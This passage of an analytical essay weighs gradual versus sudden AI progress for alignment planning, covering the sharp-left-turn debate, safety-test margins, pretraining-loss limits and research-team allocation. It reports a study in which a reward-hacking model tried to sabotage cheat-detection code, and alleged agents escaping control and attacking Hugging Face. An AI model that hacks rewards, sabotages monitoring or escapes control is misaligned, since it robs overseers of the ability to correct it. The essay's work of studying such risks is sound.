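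Byrnes proposes a test in which researchers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it textbooks on the subject and ask questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because each concept depends on others it has never learned. Nobody has run this experiment. One critic in the discussion agreed that current models would fail but thought that larger ones might succeed, since reinforcement learning could teach them to write explanations that they could use later. Another critic pointed to work by the company Sakana, which trained a network to turn a document into changes to a model's weights. Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning.

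Byrnes had already been asked about AI mathematics. He replied that models had not been inventing useful new concepts, and that one successful system depended on a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one. The later proofs partly weaken this reply. A proof can be new without containing a new concept, but a proof checker doesn't supply the ideas. The stronger part of his case concerns work that can't be checked quickly, such as running a company for years, and no AI system is known to have met his $1 billion test. In July 2026 he added a note to *Foom & Doom* defending its account of a sudden takeoff.

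Recent progress also raises the possibility that existing AI will help invent the new paradigm. Byrnes's critic argued that many improvements in AI need no deep new concepts, so existing models might automate AI research without learning as people do. Those automated researchers could then find the method that Byrnes expects. Byrnes had considered this in 2025 and thought it unlikely, but added that it would make little difference to what happened afterwards. If existing AI becomes capable enough to invent the new paradigm, that paradigm will be less necessary but more likely to arrive soon.

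### From a possible method to a scenario

None of this means that every scenario should include an unknown method. The chance that one arrives during the story matters, and so does the chance that its arrival is sudden. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the first with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, then:

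chance of another within t years = t ÷ (a + t)

The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Counting from deep learning in 2010 gives 16%, and counting from reasoning models in 2024 gives 60%. The estimate depends mostly on what counts as a paradigm. In 2025, Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years and doubted that anyone would succeed in under five, so he would not expect the new paradigm to arrive during a scenario that ends in 2029.

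Most new paradigms don't cause a jump. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the next one will start at about the level of capability where language models stop and improve at a similar rate, because companies will switch only when scaling no longer works. If one new paradigm in five caused a sudden jump, a 25% chance of a new paradigm would mean a 5% chance of a jump. A 5% chance is too low for the main storyline of a single realistic scenario, but high enough for one scenario in a set.

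Writers can describe that branch without inventing the technology for it. They can state that in March 2029 a company trains a model two years ahead of the trend. If time horizons are growing tenfold a year, this model can complete tasks about 100 times as long as expected. Any particular design would probably be wrong, as Szilard's double neutron was, and many different designs could have the same effect. In 1934, Lev Landau similarly named the condition for atomic energy without claiming to know how anyone would meet it.

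Such a scenario breaks the strict and scaling forms of the rule. It is closer to the feedback form, which already allows unnamed discoveries. But an existing technology comes with measured costs and failures, and an unexplained jump doesn't, so the writer needs other limits. The disagreement between Byrnes and Greenblatt shows how much one assumption can determine:

| | Cheap method (Byrnes) | Expensive method (Greenblatt) |
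|---|---|---|
| Who can build it | Tens of thousands of groups | A few companies |
| What people see beforehand | Small demonstrations in obscure papers | Large systems that do much of AI research |
| Time from impressive to superhuman | Up to two years, perhaps a week | Probably more than a year |
| What the trend lines show | Little before the jump | Probably a steeper slope |

A scenario can include one unexplained jump, the invention of a new method, and still explain every step after it. If the method needs little computing power and one company keeps it to itself for five years, the writer has to explain how it stays secret. If it needs a lot, the writer has to say where the chips come from. Factories and clinical trials take as long as they did before, unless the writer explains how the new AI system speeds them up.

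The size and date of the jump need a separate check, or a writer could choose whatever suits the plot. Past jumps can guide the size: the first reasoning models are a precedent for a jump of ten months of progress, while a jump of ten years would need a much better argument. The writer could state the odds of several sizes and dates, then draw from them at random before starting the story. Writing the same scenario again without the jump would show which later events depend on it. A fixed date and measure would also let readers count a false alarm if nothing happens, which they could not do with Gwern's "20XX".

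## Which kind of scenario better serves alignment preparation

Probability isn't the only thing that matters to people preparing for advanced AI, so even a 5% chance of a jump may be worth planning for. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Preparing for it includes choosing research to fund, building tests for dangerous abilities, writing software to monitor AI agents, and agreeing in advance on what would make a company stop. These jobs take months or years, so people have to start before the systems exist.

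A sudden jump is worse than ordinary fast progress because it removes the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose researchers need six months to notice a flaw in a safety method, understand it and fix it. They could do this six times if three years passed between the first AI systems that cause serious trouble and the first that nobody could stop, but not even once if only a month passed. Six months may be optimistic. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic failed to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers, programs that screen for misuse, for eleven months.

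An unlikely scenario can therefore deserve more attention than its probability suggests, as long as preparing for it helps. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such preparation does help.

### Christiano's case for known methods

In *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016), published four years before GPT-3, Paul Christiano argued that alignment researchers should prepare for AGI built with known methods. He thought developers might build this "prosaic" AGI from existing techniques, such as large neural networks and reinforcement learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Nobody knew how to align a system like that, and he saw no reason to expect that developers would learn how by building it.

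Christiano argued that if prosaic AGI is plausible, researchers may already know roughly what advanced AI will look like, so they can start alignment research and try their ideas on existing models. He was replying to people who said the research had to wait for that knowledge. In 2017 he and several colleagues used about 900 human judgements, each a choice between two short video clips, to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the same basic method to train ChatGPT.

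A scenario built only on existing technology supports alignment preparation because every system in it resembles one that researchers can already experiment on. They can't run such experiments on an unknown learning method, and an alignment technique made for the wrong design might be useless.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), openly makes similar assumptions. Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues assume that developers will keep using today's basic methods for now. They also assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't make large jumps while computing power and research effort rise gradually. They therefore design safeguards for the next few steps rather than for arbitrarily powerful AI, test their methods as models improve, and leave more distant problems for later.

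Approximate continuity assumes that ability rises smoothly with inputs such as research effort, rather than with time. If AI systems do more of the research, effort can rise quickly and ability can rise quickly with it, which the plan allows for. The breaks since 2024 mostly fit the assumption, since companies were scaling up reinforcement learning, training larger models or getting more help from AI. But outsiders rarely know how much effort goes into a model, so they would have trouble telling a real violation from a large secret investment.

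### Soares's sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that safety methods that work on weaker systems will probably fail when they are most needed. He expects some AI system to eventually apply its abilities far beyond its training and quickly master fields such as physics and bioengineering, a transition he calls the "sharp left turn". The system's abilities would carry over to new situations without its good behaviour.

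Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, partly by giving them hunger and sexual desire. These instincts served that end well enough while people had few other options. Once people understood reproduction well enough to control it, they invented contraception instead of adopting the goal of leaving more descendants. Soares also points out that the world corrects false beliefs in a way it doesn't correct bad goals. An engineer with a wrong theory of bridges will see bridges fall down, but an AI system can have the wrong goal even if all its beliefs are correct.

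If Soares is right, adding more safeguards helps less than it seems to. Five independent safeguards that each miss a dangerous system 10% of the time will all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if there is a 5% chance that a single change in the system defeats all five, the chance of complete failure is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high. An anchored scenario can hide this danger if its writer assumes that safeguards fail independently.

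In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model* (2022), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind separated the argument into three claims: that abilities will generalise to many fields at once, that earlier alignment methods will then fail, and that people won't be able to intervene. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the others. They also considered a possible defence, in which developers give a model the right goals before the transition and the model then tries to preserve them.

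Quintin Pope rejected the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Before people had culture, most of what an individual learned was lost at death. When they began to pass knowledge on, they could suddenly build on what earlier generations had learned. Developers already keep and copy what a model learns in training, so Pope sees no similar body of lost learning that AI could suddenly start to use. His argument is weaker for what models work out after training. Much of that is lost when a task ends, so a solution to continual learning might suddenly let models build on it.

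An experiment at Anthropic provides some evidence that alignment failures can appear together. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. When the model learned to cheat, its results on several unrelated tests of misalignment suddenly got worse. In 12% of trials, it also tried to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the wider misbehaviour.

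This experiment makes Soares's idea of a shared cause look more plausible. But the failure wasn't caused by a jump in general ability, and researchers found the problem and a partial remedy by experimenting on an existing model, as Christiano had recommended.

Events in 2026 also gave some warning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The state says that in July, hundreds of agents escaped and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face for more than two days. If the allegations are true, control has failed many times without causing a catastrophe. That fits gradual progress better than a single sudden failure, though it does not show what would happen after a large jump in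 capability.

### A safety margin of 3.4 points

Companies rely on abilities improving gradually when they decide how often to test their models. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) aimed to test for dangerous abilities at every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, set these intervals at a fourfold increase and three months. Because abilities improve between tests, a company also has to set its warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level.

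On Anthropic's own index, AECI, the company's best models had been improving by 13.6 points a year before Claude Mythos Preview. Three months of progress was therefore worth:

13.6 × 0.25 = 3.4 points

Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at 200 points, and a company sets its alarm 3.4 points lower, at 196.6. A model scores 196 and passes. Three months later, if progress stays on trend, its successor scores 199.4 and sets off the alarm before the ability becomes dangerous. But Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the trend. A successor with the same lead would score 205.2, so the alarm would go off only after the ability had become dangerous.

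A margin of 9.2 points would cover both three months of ordinary progress and a jump of that size. But if no jump comes, the extra 5.8 points make the alarm go off about five months earlier than necessary. With a 5% chance of such a jump at the critical test, the wider margin is worthwhile only if a missed alarm does more than about 20 times as much harm as the delay caused by an early one.

More frequent tests solve only part of the problem. Monthly testing reduces the margin needed for ordinary progress to 1.1 points, but the jump is still 5.8 points. Testing every new model before anyone uses it helps more, since even a large jump should then show up in time. That works only if the test measures the right ability and has room for higher scores. According to ai.rud.is, models had reached the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research by August 2026.

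Testing at fixed increases in effective compute should catch a jump from concentrated spending, because a much larger training run triggers a test. It could miss a jump from the kind of method Byrnes expects, which is brain-like and needs little compute.

Faster progress can also use up the margin without any jump. At 1.9 times the old rate, AECI scores rise by about 6.5 points in three months, and the company would have to test every seven weeks to keep the rise between tests within 3.4 points. A scenario that includes a change in the rate of progress would reveal this problem, so the feedback form of the no-vaporware rule is enough here.

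Continuity also matters to how companies interpret test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's new models, partly because of experience with earlier ones. A sharp left turn would undermine that argument. The report lists this possibility among the limitations, under the heading "Relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale".

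### When progress becomes "dramatically accelerated"

Anthropic has had trouble defining its threshold for progress "dramatically accelerated" by AI. An earlier version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified the wording because readers could take it to mean either that AI capabilities were advancing twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive.

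Doubling the overall pace of progress is a very different threshold from doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra estimates that doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power provides the rest of the progress. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, research work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She thinks the speed-up currently needed may be about ten times, since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make methods improve only 1.4 times as fast. According to Cotra, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, uses the overall pace.

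The company's assessments of this risk changed considerably during 2026:

| Date | Assessment |
|---|---|
| May | METR agrees that the risk from automated research was very low in February, but finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| August | Anthropic tells the public that AI is speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 5 November | METR says that models from 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |
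| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress |

In its May review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, in which the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also warned that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. A scenario writer who treats automation as all-or-nothing would make a similar mistake.

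Anthropic was less certain than the August statement suggested. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company privately estimated a figure just below two and considered one above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Such estimates are uncertain by much more than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so a threshold at exactly two can't separate a safe pace from a dangerous one.

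According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based its November decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Using forecasts this way gives the company more time when progress is gradual, but a forecast based on the trend won't warn it of a jump.

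Sixteen weeks passed between the July models and METR's public finding. At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models would have gained about eight points in that time, more than the Mythos Preview jump. Slow disclosure can make gradual progress as surprising to people outside the company as a sudden advance.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on AI training that doesn't depend on testing for particular abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict text, and that companies should use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is developing a successor to today's practice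 of reading a model's written reasoning to see what it is doing.

The Rupture Brief puts the loss of OpenAI's models at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when they began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken 2.7 years at the rate before February 2026, but takes less than five months at the rate since then. A company that planned its safety research around the old rate would have too little time.

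A limit on loss is attractive as a guard against unknown dangers because nobody has to name them first. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki admits that he doesn't know what the next abilities will be and says that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects the main methods for checking alignment to become less reliable at that level of capability. But not knowing which abilities will come next also makes it hard to choose a safe limit. As Yudkowsky remarked on seeing OpenAI's graph, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

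Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. He argues that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". For example, a limit on pretraining loss would have allowed the whole 22-point improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

Companies also divide text differently, which makes a common limit hard to define. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 910. A company that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens has an average loss of 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 1,700 has an average of 0.54 and appears to be far past the limit. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are. Some OpenAI employees replied that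 the companies could easily adjust for this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could also create a shared set of text for measuring everyone's models.

Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating and about unused progress. A company could cheat by training a powerful model never to produce the letter Z. The model's measured loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter, but it would be just as useful for most purposes. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

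The limit could itself cause a sudden jump, because unused progress would build up as an overhang. If companies applied six months of stored training methods all at once when the limit ended, the jump could be slightly larger than Mythos Preview's five-month lead. Someone could also steal the methods and use them immediately. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the benefit of the delay may outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards, and companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict the discovery of new methods as well.

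They also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training. If so, a cap on loss would delay such a system but might not prevent it. An anchored scenario can include all these problems, and writing one is a good way to find weaknesses in a proposed limit before companies adopt it.

### Dividing ten research teams

Suppose a funder can pay for ten alignment teams. Progress will be either gradual or sudden, and each team prepares for only one of these cases. If progress is gradual, the first team that prepared for it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The second lowers it by another 5 points, and the nth by another 10/n, because the first teams take the most promising projects. Preparing for a sudden jump is harder, so if one comes, the nth team that prepared for it lowers the chance by only 5/n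 points.

If the chance of a jump is p, the funder should move the tenth team to the sudden case when:

5 × p > (10 ÷ 10) × (1 − p)

If the chance of a jump is above about 17%, at least one of the ten teams should prepare for it. At 10%, all ten should prepare for gradual progress. At 20%, one should prepare for a jump, and at 50%, three should.

The answer changes if other people are already preparing for gradual progress. Suppose 30 teams are doing so and none is preparing for a jump. One more team on the gradual case would add only 10/31 of a point, so a new team should prepare for a jump when p is above 6%. But the usefulness of that work is also uncertain, because nobody can test it against the system it is meant for. If the first team on the sudden case would lower the risk by only one point instead of five, the required probabilities are much higher:

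| | First team on jumps is worth 5 points | First team on jumps is worth 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Ten teams, with nobody else working | 17% | 50% |
| One extra team, with 30 already on gradual progress | 6% | 24% |

A funder who gives a jump a 5% chance should choose preparing for gradual progress in all four cases, though only narrowly in one of them. Someone with Soares's view of the future might give it 60% and choose preparing for a jump in all four. At 10% or 20%, the decision also depends on how many people already work on each problem and whether preparation for a jump can succeed.

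Some work helps whether progress is gradual or sudden. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder in both cases for anyone to steal a model and for a model to copy itself. If a team doing such work lowers the risk by 3 points in either case, its expected benefit is 3 points at any value of p. At a 10% chance of a jump, a fourth team on gradual progress would add 2.25 points, and a first team on jumps would add 0.5. A scenario with a jump is therefore useful for finding safeguards that work in both cases.

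### One main story and one unexplained jump

A set of scenarios can serve both purposes if its main story follows the feedback form of the rule and one branch contains an unexplained jump. Alignment researchers can use the main story to choose experiments, estimate costs and decide which tests they will need next. They can use the branch to check whether each safeguard would still work if the next model were two years ahead of the trend, and whether the same jump could defeat several safeguards at once.

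Writers have to add such a branch deliberately, because a sensible method can exclude it. When CFG narrowed down its 512 combinations of yes-or-no answers, it discarded those in which AI research isn't automated and nobody has solved alignment for advanced AI. CFG reasoned that AI systems would then be less likely to become powerful, which made alignment less urgent. That is reasonable if advanced AI comes from automating today's research, but it excludes the future Byrnes fears, in which a few people discover a much better method without automated researchers.

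The set also needs signs that would show which story is happening. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their computing power. Combined with test results, these figures could help to distinguish the two stories:

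| Sign | Main story | Branch with a jump |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | Rises as progress speeds up | May hardly change beforehand |
| Ability for a given amount of computing power | Improves over several models | Leaps in one model |
| Use of computing power | Shifts between familiar stages of training | May shift abruptly to an unfamiliar kind of training |
| Results on separate alignment tests | Get worse at different times, if at all | May get worse together |

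No single sign is conclusive. Suppose the jump branch has a 5% chance, and researchers see a sign that is eight times as likely in that branch as in the main story. The odds rise from 5:95 to 40:95, or a probability of about 30%. In the example with ten teams, that would justify moving at least one team to jumps, provided the first team assigned there is worth 5 points.

Waiting for a second sign reduces false alarms. A rule triggered by any model five points above Anthropic's trend would have set off an alarm at Mythos Preview, whereas someone who waited for Opus 4.7 later that month would have been less worried. But the wait was short only because Anthropic happened to release the two models so close together.

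If the most important step takes a week, as Byrnes thinks possible, researchers won't have time to retrain staff or design new safeguards after seeing a sign of it, so they need to agree on the response beforehand. For example, a company could test a model repeatedly during training and pause automatically if its score exceeds the forecast by more than the safety margin. Staff can rehearse that response with today's models by deliberately setting the forecast too low, and they don't need to know what might cause a real jump.
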